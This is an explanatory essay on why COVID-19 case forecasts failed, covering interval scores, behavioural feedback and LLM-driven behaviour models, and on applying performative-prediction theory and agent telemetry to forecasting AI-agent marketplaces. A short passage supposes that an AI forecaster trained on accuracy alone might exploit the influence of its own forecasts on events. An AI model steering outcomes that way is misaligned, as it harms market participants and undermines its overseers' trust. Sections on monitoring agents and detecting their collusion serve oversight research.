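In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams submitted forecasts every week, and the Hub archived them so that researchers could score them later. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly reported cases by 24 teams. The forecasts were for one to four weeks ahead and covered July 2020 to December 2021.

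Each forecast came with prediction intervals. **Interval coverage** is the share of outcomes that fall inside them, so a reliable 95% interval should miss only one outcome in twenty. Coverage of the 95% intervals dropped below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The Hub's ensemble, the median of all the teams' forecasts, was one of the most reliable models, but its coverage for US states and territories was below 50% in November 2020, even for forecasts only one week ahead.

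Coverage alone is not enough to judge a forecast, because a forecaster can improve it by making the intervals uselessly wide. A second measure therefore penalises width as well as misses. For one interval, from *l* to *u*, the score is

score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) · *d*

where *d* is how far outside the interval the outcome falls and *α* is the share of outcomes that should fall outside, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Suppose one team gives a 95% interval of 900 to 1,100 cases and another gives 600 to 1,600. If there are 1,050 cases, the teams score 200 and 1,000, and the narrow interval wins because lower is better. If there are 1,200 cases, the narrow interval scores 200 + 40 × 100 = 4,200, and the wide one still scores 1,000.

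The **weighted interval score** (WIS) combines the scores of *K* such intervals with the error of the median forecast *m*, where *y* is the outcome:

WIS = (|*y* − *m*| / 2 + Σₖ (*α*ₖ / 2) · scoreₖ) / (*K* + ½)

The Hub's case forecasts had 50%, 80% and 95% intervals. Lopez and colleagues compared each model's weighted interval score (WIS) with that of a baseline. The baseline predicted no change from the latest week, with a margin based on past week-to-week changes. Only 7 of 22 models beat it for states and territories, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole.

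The forecasts were generally too low when cases were rising and too high when cases were falling. Teams most often predicted an increase when cases were about to peak. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, after repeated periods when too few of the reported numbers fell within the prediction intervals. In the last set it posted, the reported numbers fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places, even for forecasts made one week ahead.

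One model, LNQ-ens1, did much better. It combined three machine-learning models, and its team adjusted their weights by hand every week based on the previous week's results. Its 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic scale. This suggests that frequent adjustment can work, but Lopez and colleagues could not determine which part of the method made the difference. The team also stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

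Of the 26 US models examined, only three assumed that distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Only one of those three, CU-select, beat the baseline both for the states and for the whole country. An assumption about behaviour improves a forecast only if it is roughly right. *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* (Bagaforo, Dupas and colleagues, 2026) also found that only half of 105 models had any behavioural component.

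### Why death forecasts did better

Forecasts of deaths had a better record. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble's weighted interval score, for which lower is better, was 39% below the baseline's, and its 95% prediction intervals covered 90% of outcomes. It was the only model that beat the baseline in every location.

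Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because reported cases rise and fall before deaths do, and nearly all the models used case data. Most people who will die in the next two or three weeks are already infected, so a change in behaviour today will hardly affect the number of deaths in that period. The change can affect reported cases much sooner, and case forecasters had no comparable early signal.

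The advantage was smaller when trends changed quickly. Death forecasts were too low during rises and too high during declines. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes. Forecasts for four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those for one week ahead.

Predicting when deaths would peak was harder still. In *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021), who were members of IHME's forecasting team, compared seven models, including IHME's own. The median error in the predicted date of a peak was 8 days for forecasts made one week before it and 29 days for those made eight weeks before.

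### Resetting the state and modelling the reaction

*Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) looked for features that accurate models had in common. It analysed 490,210 forecasts from 61 models, made between April 2020 and March 2021, of weekly US deaths up to 20 weeks ahead.

Many of the models simulated transmission by moving people between compartments, typically susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed (SEIR). Most of these compartmental models did worse than curve-fitting, machine learning and ensembles at horizons of up to four or five weeks, but did better at longer horizons. The most accurate group on average, at both short and long horizons, was the compartmental models whose teams reset the model's state to match recent data before projecting. Only 9% of the models were reset this way, some of them with a Kalman filter. The teams that did this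 may also have been more skilled in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that resetting improved accuracy.

To test the features directly, Rahmandad and colleagues built a simple model called SEIRb, in which the perceived risk of death changes the transmission rate *β*:

*β* = *β*₀ · *w* / (1 + *α* · *f*′)^*γ*

Here *β*₀ is the rate when nobody takes precautions, *w* is the effect of weather, and *f*′ is perceived risk, which follows the death rate with a delay. The parameters *α* (unrelated to the *α* in the interval score) and *γ* set how strongly people and governments respond. If *α* · *f*′ is 1 and *γ* is 2, transmission falls to a quarter of its normal rate. The model allows caution to grow faster than it fades. It can produce several waves without any outside cause, because rising deaths make people careful, which reduces infections, and people then relax.

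The researchers calibrated SEIRb for 53 states and territories on 46 weekly dates, each time using only the deaths and cases reported by then. They then removed one feature at a time:

| Version | Accuracy of death forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead |
|---|---|
| Full SEIRb | Better than the median ensemble, and second among all models beyond 5 weeks |
| No reaction to deaths | Significantly worse than the ensemble and worse than most individual models |
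| No resetting of the state | Worse at first, but not beyond 8 weeks |
| No weather effect | Worse, especially at longer horizons |

The reaction to deaths mattered most, and it may also explain why the benefit of resetting the state faded. If a simulation starts with too many infected people, the extra deaths make the simulated population more cautious, which gradually reduces the error.

Rahmandad and colleagues use the same feedback to explain why so many models failed to beat a forecast of no change. People become more cautious when infections rise and less cautious when infections fall, which pulls the number of people each infected person infects towards one. At one, infections stay constant, as the no-change forecast predicts.

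IHME's later model also reacted to projected deaths. Its most likely scenario switched distancing measures on or off when those deaths crossed 8 per million people per day. The model was among the most accurate at longer horizons, but in Cramer and colleagues' evaluation its 95% intervals covered only 59% of outcomes up to four weeks ahead.

Unlike the Hub's teams, SEIRb's designers already knew how the pandemic had developed, and they acknowledge that this probably helped them. The test also ended before the Delta and Omicron variants and covered only deaths, so it does not show that SEIRb would have predicted the case surges that the Hub's models missed.

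### How much of the error came from behaviour

If forecasters overlooked people's growing caution, that could explain why forecasts often kept rising when cases were about to peak. But it would also have made forecasts too high while cases were rising, and they were too low. Something else must have made the waves grow faster than expected, such as people relaxing, colder weather or a more contagious variant.

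The Delta and Omicron variants drove two of the three waves in which interval coverage collapsed, and no rule about caution could have predicted when a new variant would arrive. The winter 2020 wave is better evidence about behaviour because it came before both. But the season was changing too, and Friedman and colleagues think different assumptions about its effect explain why forecasts made that autumn diverged.

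Unreliable data do not seem to be the main cause. When Lopez and colleagues left out weeks whose case counts were later revised, or weeks with unusual counts, their results hardly changed. But leaving out those weeks does not remove the ordinary delay between an infection and its appearance in the data, because that delay affects every week.

Policy is hard to separate from behaviour, since people stay at home both because they are afraid and because the government orders them to. *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling* (Proverbio, Tessarin and Giordano, 2025) points out that a single transmission rate combines behaviour, policy and changes in the virus. A team that refits this rate every week can track their combined effect but can't tell which of them caused a change or what will happen next.

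*Modeling the impact of hospitalization-induced behavioral changes on SARS-COV-2 spread* (2025) gives more direct evidence by fitting models with and without a behavioural response to the same New York City data. The model without behaviour fitted the first wave reasonably well but overestimated daily hospitalisations at the end of the second by 104%. It also estimated that public health measures were about 55% effective in the first wave, compared with 26% in the model with behaviour. Leaving out the public's voluntary response probably made the official measures look more effective than they were.

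*The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a related distortion in models fitted to first-wave deaths from 20 US locations. Models with a constant transmission rate gave lower estimates of how contagious the virus was than models that included behaviour, yet they predicted more infections in total. Both errors also appeared in tests on synthetic epidemics with known parameters. In a constant-rate model, a wave can end only when too few susceptible people are left, whereas real waves also end because people become careful. Calibration made up for the missing behaviour with a wrong parameter value, so a good fit to the first wave was a poor guide to what would follow.

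### Measuring behaviour or modelling it

Modellers can include behaviour by feeding in data on it or by writing a rule for how people react. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compared the two approaches for the first wave in nine places, including London, New York, Jakarta and the South African province of Gauteng. One model used Google's data on people's movements. Another moved susceptible people into and out of a cautious group with a lower risk of infection, and a third reduced transmission directly as reported deaths rose.

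The model with a cautious group had the smallest average error in seven of the nine places, although it used no data on behaviour. But on a criterion that penalises extra fitted parameters, the model with movement data ranked best in five places and the one with a cautious group in four. In forecasts up to four weeks ahead, the model with a cautious group often matched or beat the one with movement data, but no model was best everywhere.

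Movement data measure trips, which are only loosely related to risky contacts. In Bogotá and Gauteng, people moved around less in early 2020 because of emergency measures, so the model put the turning point in March or April even though cases and deaths kept rising. A forecast also depends on future movements, which the team has to assume.

Rules have the opposite weakness of assuming that people react in a regular way. Proverbio and colleagues found in survey data from Italian regions that awareness, beliefs and trust explained people's protective behaviour poorly. A rule like the one in SEIRb can still work for a whole population if individual differences average out, but it explains little about why anyone becomes careful.

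Models with similar accuracy also gave different estimates of how contagious the disease was. In Santiago de Chile, the model with movement data and the one with a cautious group fitted deaths about equally well, with normalised errors of 0.24 and 0.25. But the first implied that each infected person would initially infect 4.2 others, and the second only 1.87.

### Language models as the behavioural component

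Researchers have begun to replace fixed rules with language models. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called GABLE on data from France. The system starts with diaries in which people recorded their contacts before the pandemic. Each week, a language model receives a diary, the person's age, the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and predicts which contacts that person would keep. A conventional epidemic model uses the remaining contacts to calculate new infections and hospital admissions, which go into the next week's prompt.

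The team used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to make 13 four-week forecasts for the autumn of 2020. GABLE's average WIS was 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the same epidemic model with movement data and 3,047 to 4,148 for three statistical methods. GABLE's 95% intervals covered 96.2% of outcomes, while those of the other methods covered 71.2% to 82.7%. At one week ahead, GABLE tied with the best statistical method, so its advantage came from the later weeks.

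The comparison favoured GABLE in one respect, because the version with movement data kept contacts at their latest level for all four weeks, while GABLE could change them as the simulated epidemic developed. A simple rule like SEIRb's could also adjust contacts, but the researchers did not test one, so it is unclear how much the language model itself contributed. GABLE also still needed weekly calibration, in which the team refitted a factor that scales all contacts up or down.

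GABLE's largest errors were in forecasts that extended into France's second lockdown. The team assumed in its prompts that existing restrictions would continue, and GABLE simulated up to about 50% more contacts than when it was later given the actual restrictions. When it was given them in advance, its average error rose from 2.8% for one-week forecasts to 21.7% for four-week forecasts. IHME's March projection had also failed because of a wrong assumption about policy.

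The language model may also have learned about the pandemic during training. Mao and colleagues removed the dates and the name of the disease from the prompts, and the results were similar when they hid more clues or revealed the episode. This is reassuring, but the model could still have recognised the episode, and only a forecast of a new epidemic would rule that out.

*SL-BiLEM* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model the smaller role of reading policy documents and estimating how strict each measure is. A small neural network then learns from case data how well people comply. The network's estimate of compliance cannot fall when risk rises, must change smoothly, and can change by only a limited amount each day.

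In one test, the researchers trained several models on a period with only mild restrictions and then introduced a strict lockdown. SL-BiLEM's error rose by 53%, compared with 120% for a standard SEIR model with a fixed policy effect and 1,142% for a purely data-driven neural network, which had been the most accurate model before the lockdown. SL-BiLEM received information about the new policy, which GABLE did not have for its forecasts, so the result doesn't show that SL-BiLEM can predict a policy change, only that it can handle an announced one.

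### From people to software agents

The COVID-19 forecasts are good reason for marketplace operators to doubt that frequent recalibration will be enough when agents react to one another. They also suggest that modelling the reaction with a simple rule can help a great deal. A model of a trading platform might use recent losses the way SEIRb uses recent deaths, with users tightening their agents' limits after prices fall and relaxing them again in calmer weeks.

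It is unclear how well such a rule would work for agents. Most people became careful or relaxed over days or weeks, so modellers who received new data every week could see the change while it was happening. Wang and colleagues' limit on daily changes in compliance is plausible for people but would be a mistake in modelling agents whose vendor can replace the underlying language model overnight.

Agents are also easier to forecast than epidemics in some ways. Epidemic modellers had to infer contacts from phone data, while a marketplace can log every search and order. If agents usually search before they buy, searches could help predict orders, as cases helped predict deaths. Searches themselves would have no such early indicator, so forecasts of them might be as poor as the case forecasts. An operator can also include its own planned changes to fees or limits in its simulation, which would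 avoid some errors like those GABLE made before the lockdown, but it could not include a vendor's unannounced update.

Operators using any forecasting method should compare its forecasts with a simple prediction of no change. They should also check interval coverage separately for periods when orders rise or fall quickly, because good coverage in quiet weeks can hide a complete failure in a surge. But Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models only on turning points, because this rewards a model that always predicts extreme changes.

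## Recalibration when the system reacts to the forecast

People became more careful as COVID-19 deaths rose, and would have done so without a published forecast. A modeller can write a rule for this reaction because the simulation already includes deaths. Reactions to the forecast itself, or to a policy that depends on it, are harder to model. If agents sell because the marketplace has published a crash warning, rather than because the price is falling, the warning helps to cause the crash. Even a private warning changes the outcome if the operator suspends trading because of it. Recalibrating on the resulting data can then make the forecast more or less accurate.

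### Lucas's objection to policy simulations

Economists of the 1960s and 1970s fitted large models to past data and used them to compare policies. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that these comparisons were invalid:

1. The equations in such a model describe people's decision rules, such as how much of their income they spend.
2. People choose rules that suit their circumstances, including the policies they expect, so a different policy leads them to different rules.
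3. A change of policy therefore alters the very equations that the economist is using to predict its effects.

One of his examples concerns inflation. Businesses see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, businesses mistake part of the rise for stronger demand and produce more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inflation has averaged 2% and each percentage point above that has raised output by 0.5%. A model fitted to this period would predict that permanent inflation of 4% keeps output 1% higher. But once businesses expect 4%, they stop mistaking the price rises for stronger demand, and the gain disappears.

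Lucas thought short-term forecasts were mostly safe from this problem because forecasters already adjusted their equations to recent errors, which works while people's rules change slowly. He denied that successful forecasts were evidence that policy simulations were accurate. Some policies also change behaviour immediately. For example, if a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people start spending a larger share of their after-tax income.

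The usual objection is that some relationships survive a change of policy, and Lucas agreed that some should. He expected producers' ability to shift output from one period to another to be fairly stable, since it depends on factors such as whether goods can be stored. Keynesian economists also disputed how much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s his critique could explain. In a marketplace, a new fee would leave a hard spending cap in place until the user edits it, but it might change the agents' sensitivity to price. A simulation that contains a copy of the agents' language model can include the new fee in the model's input, which gets closer to what Lucas asked for than an equation with a fixed *b*.

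### When a public forecast can come true

Public forecasts seem to lead to an infinite regress. The forecaster allows for people's reaction and publishes a corrected number, people react to that number instead, and so on. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a correct public forecast can exist all the same. Write *P* for the published forecast and *R*(*P*) for the outcome that follows it. The forecast comes true if

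*P* = *R*(*P*)

They proved that such a *P* exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and *R* is continuous (has no jumps). The general proof uses a theorem from topology, but the single-number case is simple. Let *P* be the forecast share of buying agents that hold off. If the operator publishes 0%, the actual share cannot be lower than the forecast, and if it publishes 100%, the actual share cannot be higher. Because *R* has no jumps, the actual share must equal the forecast for at least one value from 0% to 100%.

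If the outcome jumps when the forecast crosses some value, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the forecast is the share of buying agents that will hold off, and all sellers cut their prices if it is 50% or more. If 70% of buying agents hold off after a forecast below 50%, and 30% after a forecast of 50% or more, every forecast is wrong. Human sellers would probably react at different points, which would smooth out the jump, but selling agents that run on the same language model could all react at the same point.

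Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies a correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg and Modigliani complained in a 1965 reply, *Reflexive Prediction*, that a critic had misunderstood their theorem. The theorem does not show that a forecaster who keeps correcting the number will eventually reach one that is still correct after people react to it.

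### When repeated refitting catches up

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when the forecaster does catch up. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. Let *θ* be a model's parameters and ℓ(*z*; *θ*) its loss, or error, on a data point *z*. The data now depend on the model, so *D*(*θ*) stands for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Three definitions follow:

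- The **sensitivity** *ε* limits how strongly the data react. Changing the parameters by one unit shifts the distribution by at most *ε* units, where the size of a shift is the average distance that probability has to move.
- A **performatively stable** model has the lowest expected loss on the data that it produces itself: *θ*ˢ minimises E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)] with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ˢ). Refitting it returns the same model.
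- A **performatively optimal** model has the lowest expected loss when each candidate faces the data that it would produce: *θ*ᵒ minimises E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)] with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

The theorem also needs two properties of the loss. Its strong convexity *γ* is the least its slope must change when *θ* moves by one unit. Its smoothness *β* is the most its slope can change when either *θ* or the data move by one unit. Repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if

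*ε* < *γ* / *β*

To see why, we can compare two models whose parameters differ by 1. Their data differ by at most *ε*, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most *βε*. Moving *θ* by one unit changes the slope by at least *γ*, so the best fits to the two sets of data are at most *βε*/*γ* apart. If *βε*/*γ* is below 1, every refit brings the two models closer together and brings any model closer to the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed examples in which refitting never converges because one of the conditions fails.

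#### An example with one number

Suppose that each morning the marketplace publishes a forecast of the share of agents that will hold off that day, and refits by using the previous day's actual share as the new forecast. The higher the forecast, the more sellers cut their prices and the fewer agents hold off. With squared error as the loss, *γ* and *β* are equal, so refitting converges if the sensitivity is below 1.

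| Reaction | Actual share (%) | First five forecasts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 75 − 0.5 × forecast | 60, 45, 52.5, 48.8, 50.6 |
| Borderline | 100 − forecast | 60, 40, 60, 40, 60 |
| Strong | 110 − 1.2 × forecast | 60, 38, 64.4, 32.7, 70.7 |

A forecast of 50% would come true in all three cases, but refitting reaches that forecast only in the first. With the strong reaction, the swings grow until the forecast alternates between 0% and 100%. If agents react within the hour, refitting every hour only makes this happen sooner.

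Correcting the forecast only part of the way can help. With a gain of 0.8, as in the earlier survey example, the forecasts under the strong reaction are 60, 42.4, 55.8, 45.6 and 53.3, which converge. But this works only because a higher forecast lowers the actual share. If agents instead wait because they read that others are waiting, the actual share might be 1.2 × forecast − 10. A forecast of 60% then produces 62%, a forecast of 62% produces 64.4%, and a lower gain only slows the rise. Palacio-Vera's examples of the two cases are traffic jams, where people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and bank runs, where they do the same.

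The operator could also estimate how strongly the outcome reacts to the forecast. In the strong case, lowering the forecast from 60% to 38% raised the outcome from 38% to 64.4%, which implies a slope of −1.2 if nothing else changed. The operator can then solve directly for the forecast that matches its own outcome, 50%, at least until a new model version changes how agents react. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) similarly uses data from earlier rounds to improve convergence.

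Recalibration is harder for a twin that publishes many numbers. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just past the threshold, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient method. Strong reactions also make uncertainty harder to report because, according to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), the sensitivity that governs convergence also determines whether prediction intervals achieve their stated coverage.

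### Memory and competing forecasters

So far, each day's outcome has depended only on that day's forecast. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let it depend on the previous outcome as well. In one of their examples,

outcome = 1 + *ε* × previous outcome + *ε* × forecast

Refitting sets the forecast equal to the previous outcome, which doubles the effect, so refitting converges only if *ε* is below 0.5 instead of 1. At *ε* = 0.6, the gap between successive forecasts grows by 20% with each refit. Waiting for the population to settle before each refit raises that growth to 50%.

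Memory can also dampen the swings. Suppose each day's share is the average of the previous day's share and the strong reaction in the table. A forecast that starts at 60% then moves to 49% and next to 50.1%. This damping would disappear if all the agents responded within minutes.

A trading ecosystem could easily have several twins, since each broker and exchange has reason to build one. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) proved that several forecasters of the same outcome can reach a stable and optimal result, but that their forecasts can become chaotic if they update too aggressively. A standard condition for convergence is that the squares of all the forecasters' *βε*/*γ* values add up to less than 1. If the values are equal, each must be below 0.5 with four forecasters and below 0.1 with a hundred. With one forecaster, this becomes the original condition,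 as *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) notes.

*Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) models two competing banks that learn which borrowers to accept and what interest to charge, while the borrowers choose between them. Each bank's strategy also converges, but the game's parameters determine whether both banks end up with the same one.

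*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the limit on sensitivity. The forecaster uses a learning method whose average loss eventually gets as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight, then picks at random among all the models it has produced. This mixture is stable however people react, even with several forecasters. A similar guarantee holds when people remember earlier forecasts.

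This kind of stability can have little practical use. In the earlier example with a jump at 50%, a forecaster who publishes the average of all past outcomes will settle near 50%. No other fixed number would have fit the same data better, but the actual share is 70% on some days and 30% on others, so every forecast is off by about 20 points.

### Stable forecasts and bad outcomes

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close when the reaction is weak and the loss is well behaved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two models can be far apart when the reaction is stronger.

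*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an extreme case, in which the probability of an event, such as a market crash, nearly follows the forecast. The crash probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point lower for forecasts above that. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, because crashes follow about half of the forecasts. But the average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible, compared with 0.01 for always publishing 0% or always publishing 100%. Refitting would not reveal this, because no other forecast does better on the data that the 50% forecasts produce.

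Even the most accurate forecast can be disastrous if publishing it makes a crash more likely. Publishing a 0% chance of a crash and publishing a 100% chance are equally accurate, but crashes happen 1% of the time after the first forecast and 99% after the second. The operator's objective therefore has to account for crashes as well as accuracy. However, an objective that rewards calm markets can also reward false reassurance.

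An AI forecaster might exploit such effects if its training rewards accuracy alone. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider training that ignores the forecast's influence on events. The resulting predictions still match the forecaster's beliefs after it has made them. Such predictions are honest, but they can bring about a crash.

### Who should see a twin's forecasts

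Publishing forecasts gives all users the same information and lets outsiders check them. Lucas also favoured openness about policy, arguing that policymakers who want to forecast people's responses must take them "into their confidence", because those responses become predictable only when people and the forecaster share a view of what is coming. However, thousands of agents may read a published crash warning at the same moment and sell. Some might also place or withhold orders to manipulate the next forecast.

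Restricting forecasts to the operator and a regulator keeps agents from reacting to them directly, but nobody else can check the twin, and anyone with access could trade on the forecasts. Agents may also learn to infer the forecasts from the operator's actions. If fees rise whenever the twin predicts trouble, agents can learn to treat a higher fee as a warning.

Private forecasts also complicate recalibration. Suppose the twin predicts a 10% fall, the operator pauses trading, and the price falls by only 2%. If the operator recalibrates the twin without accounting for the pause, the twin will underestimate how inclined agents are to sell, and its next warning will be too weak. The operator has to record its own actions and include them in the simulation.

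Delaying publication until the forecast period is over lets outsiders score the forecasts but prevents anyone from reading them in time to affect the outcome. For a forecast of the next hour's orders, an hour's delay is enough. But users get no advance warning, and agents could still learn from the archived forecasts to guess the twin's current one.

Given these drawbacks, an operator could treat forecasts differently according to the reaction they are likely to cause. It could publish routine forecasts of order volumes immediately, and release crash warnings to the public only after a delay. It could also announce in advance how it will act on those warnings, preferably with gradual measures. A rule that pauses trading at a fixed crash probability creates a jump that can leave no correct forecast, whereas a fee that rises smoothly with the risk avoids such a jump. Farina and Perdomo cite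 a real example from Wisconsin, where schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and actual graduation rates change abruptly at that point.

Before publishing routine forecasts permanently, the operator could publish them only on randomly chosen days and compare the outcomes with those on the other days. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) uses the same comparison to define the effect of deploying a forecasting system. Refitting a system that is always in use cannot provide this comparison. Users would go without forecasts on some days, and agents that remember earlier forecasts would blur the difference between the two kinds of day. The experiment would also reveal little about the effects of crash warnings, which are too rare for such a comparison and too risky to publish as a test.

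## What deployed agents and their users would have to report

In the examples so far, the marketplace operator has had order totals and an occasional survey of users. These can show roughly how many agents are waiting to buy, but not that a vendor has replaced the language model behind half of them. To detect that, a twin would need telemetry, which is data a deployed system automatically reports about its own operation. Much of this data already exists, but AI companies, marketplaces and users each see only part of it.

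### From estimates to signals

What agents have to report depends on what the twin estimates. To track the state, the operator needs to know how many agents are present and what they are trying to do. If an agent places no orders, the operator could tell whether it is waiting for a lower price only from its instructions and memory. To estimate a parameter such as *b*, the agents' sensitivity to price, the operator needs all the prices that agents saw, including the ones they turned down, which an order log leaves out. To notice a change in structure, the operator needs to know which language model version and tools each agent has.

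How often to report a quantity depends on how fast it changes. The share of agents holding off can drift within a few rounds, while users change their habits over weeks. A model swap is immediate, so it should be reported when it happens, not in the next scheduled report.

| To estimate | Signal needed | How often | Who can see it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population size and turnover | A lasting identifier for each agent, with start and stop times | Every round | Companies that run agents, for their own; marketplaces, for agents that identify themselves |
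| Model and version | The exact version behind each decision | At every change | The AI company, and often the business running the agent |
| Instructions and tools | The user's goals and limits, the tools available and the tools used | At every change; tool use every round | The user and the company running the agent |
| Actions | Searches, prices seen, orders and decisions not to buy | Every round | The company running the agent; the marketplace, for its own site only |
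| Messages between agents | Sender, receiver, time and subject | Every round | The companies running the two agents, and any platform that carries the message |
| Memory | What the agent stores and later reads back | Each time | Whoever runs the agent |
| User oversight | Approvals, interruptions and changed limits | Daily | The company whose product the user controls the agent with |
| Outcomes | Whether the buyer received, kept or returned the item | Once known, often weeks later | The seller, the marketplace and the user |

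The twin needs a list of the tools agents can use and a list of the tools they have used. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on reporting security incidents, makes the same distinction. Records of use describe ordinary days, but in a market crash agents may turn to tools they have hardly used before, such as one that cancels all open orders.

The volume of data would be large but manageable. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) puts the output of 50 agents in a company at over 10,000 interactions an hour. At that rate, the 10,000 agents in the marketplace would produce over 2 million an hour.

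### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses three ways to find out where, how and by whom agents are used. It focuses mainly on accountability for harm, but each measure would also supply part of the table. The paper distinguishes the deployer, which runs an agent and offers it to users, from the services the agent uses, such as a marketplace. The deployer can in principle see everything that enters and leaves the agent, while a service can see only the requests it receives.

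**Agent identifiers** are labels on an agent's outputs. A label may show only that an agent was involved, or it may identify a particular agent. It can also link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the tools, the user's goals and the companies responsible. A general label would be enough to count orders from agents, but measuring turnover requires a unique label that stays the same between visits.

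**Real-time monitoring** checks activity as it happens so that the deployer can step in, and it doesn't require anyone to store the data. Some problems appear only across many agents, so Chan and colleagues suggest combining information about multiple agents, for example to look for correlated price movements that may indicate collusion. A twin could use the same arrangement to estimate agents' intentions. Each deployer's monitor could count how many of the deployer's agents are waiting for a lower price and send the marketplace only that number. The count would arrive much faster than survey results, but someone would have to check how often the monitor misclassifies an agent's intention.

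**Activity logs** record an agent's inputs and outputs for later study. Chan and colleagues suggest using the logs of several agents to model how a malfunction could spread between them, which is close to what a twin would do. They also note that investigators may have to link two agents' logs if one agent continues the other's work. Without that link, a twin would count the handover as one agent leaving and an unrelated one arriving.

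*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says that, for the language model, such logs should contain the prompts, outside information such as web pages, the reasoning, the planned actions and the final outputs. The web pages would include the prices that the operator needs to estimate *b*. But deployers do not always keep these records. Chan and colleagues report that some cloud providers offer business customers a service without logging, and that Google's version deleted its logs after 72 hours.

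### What developers have built since

Technical standards for identifying agents have advanced considerably. The survey *AI Identity* (2026) finds that two protocols cover the most common interactions, A2A for those between agents and MCP (with the OAuth 2.1 login standard) for those between agents and tools. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes identity tokens that also carry the agent's model, provider and version. If agents attached such a token to every order, a marketplace could detect a model swap from the first order after it.

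*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that most of the widely deployed agents it documents do not disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI. It found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. Nearly all the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so reliable notices from three companies would alert a twin to most model changes.

Monitoring is already fast enough for a marketplace with a round every few minutes, even with an ordinary dashboard. In a test on five agents that handled online orders, Pathak and Jain's system detected rule violations in about 8 milliseconds, compared with about 15 seconds for the dashboard.

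Logs are harder for outsiders to check. Quadri (2026) argues in *KYA* that leading monitoring platforms produce audit records for the operator's own use, without the cryptographic proof a third party would need to verify them. Quadri's own software is meant to provide that proof. Without such proof, a marketplace would have to take another company's logs on trust.

### A common format for logs

The leading attempt at a shared format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for the details that software should record when an agent starts, calls a language model or uses a tool. Every record must include the type of operation and the AI provider. Where available, it must also include the agent's identifier and version, the conversation the record belongs to and the model requested.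 Software leaves out the user's messages and the agent's instructions unless the operator chooses to record them.

Reporting the name of the model that answered is recommended but not required, although a twin needs this entry most. In the documentation's examples, software requests "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" responds. If the vendor later points "gpt-4" to a newer version, the request will look the same and only the optional entry will change. The provider's name can also be wrong, because many services offer other companies' models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's.

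Microsoft's VS Code Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can all export telemetry through OpenTelemetry. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the default records include details such as model names and durations but omit prompts and tool arguments, which can be sensitive. A shopping agent's default record could show that it used its ordering tool at 14:05, but not what it ordered or how much it offered.

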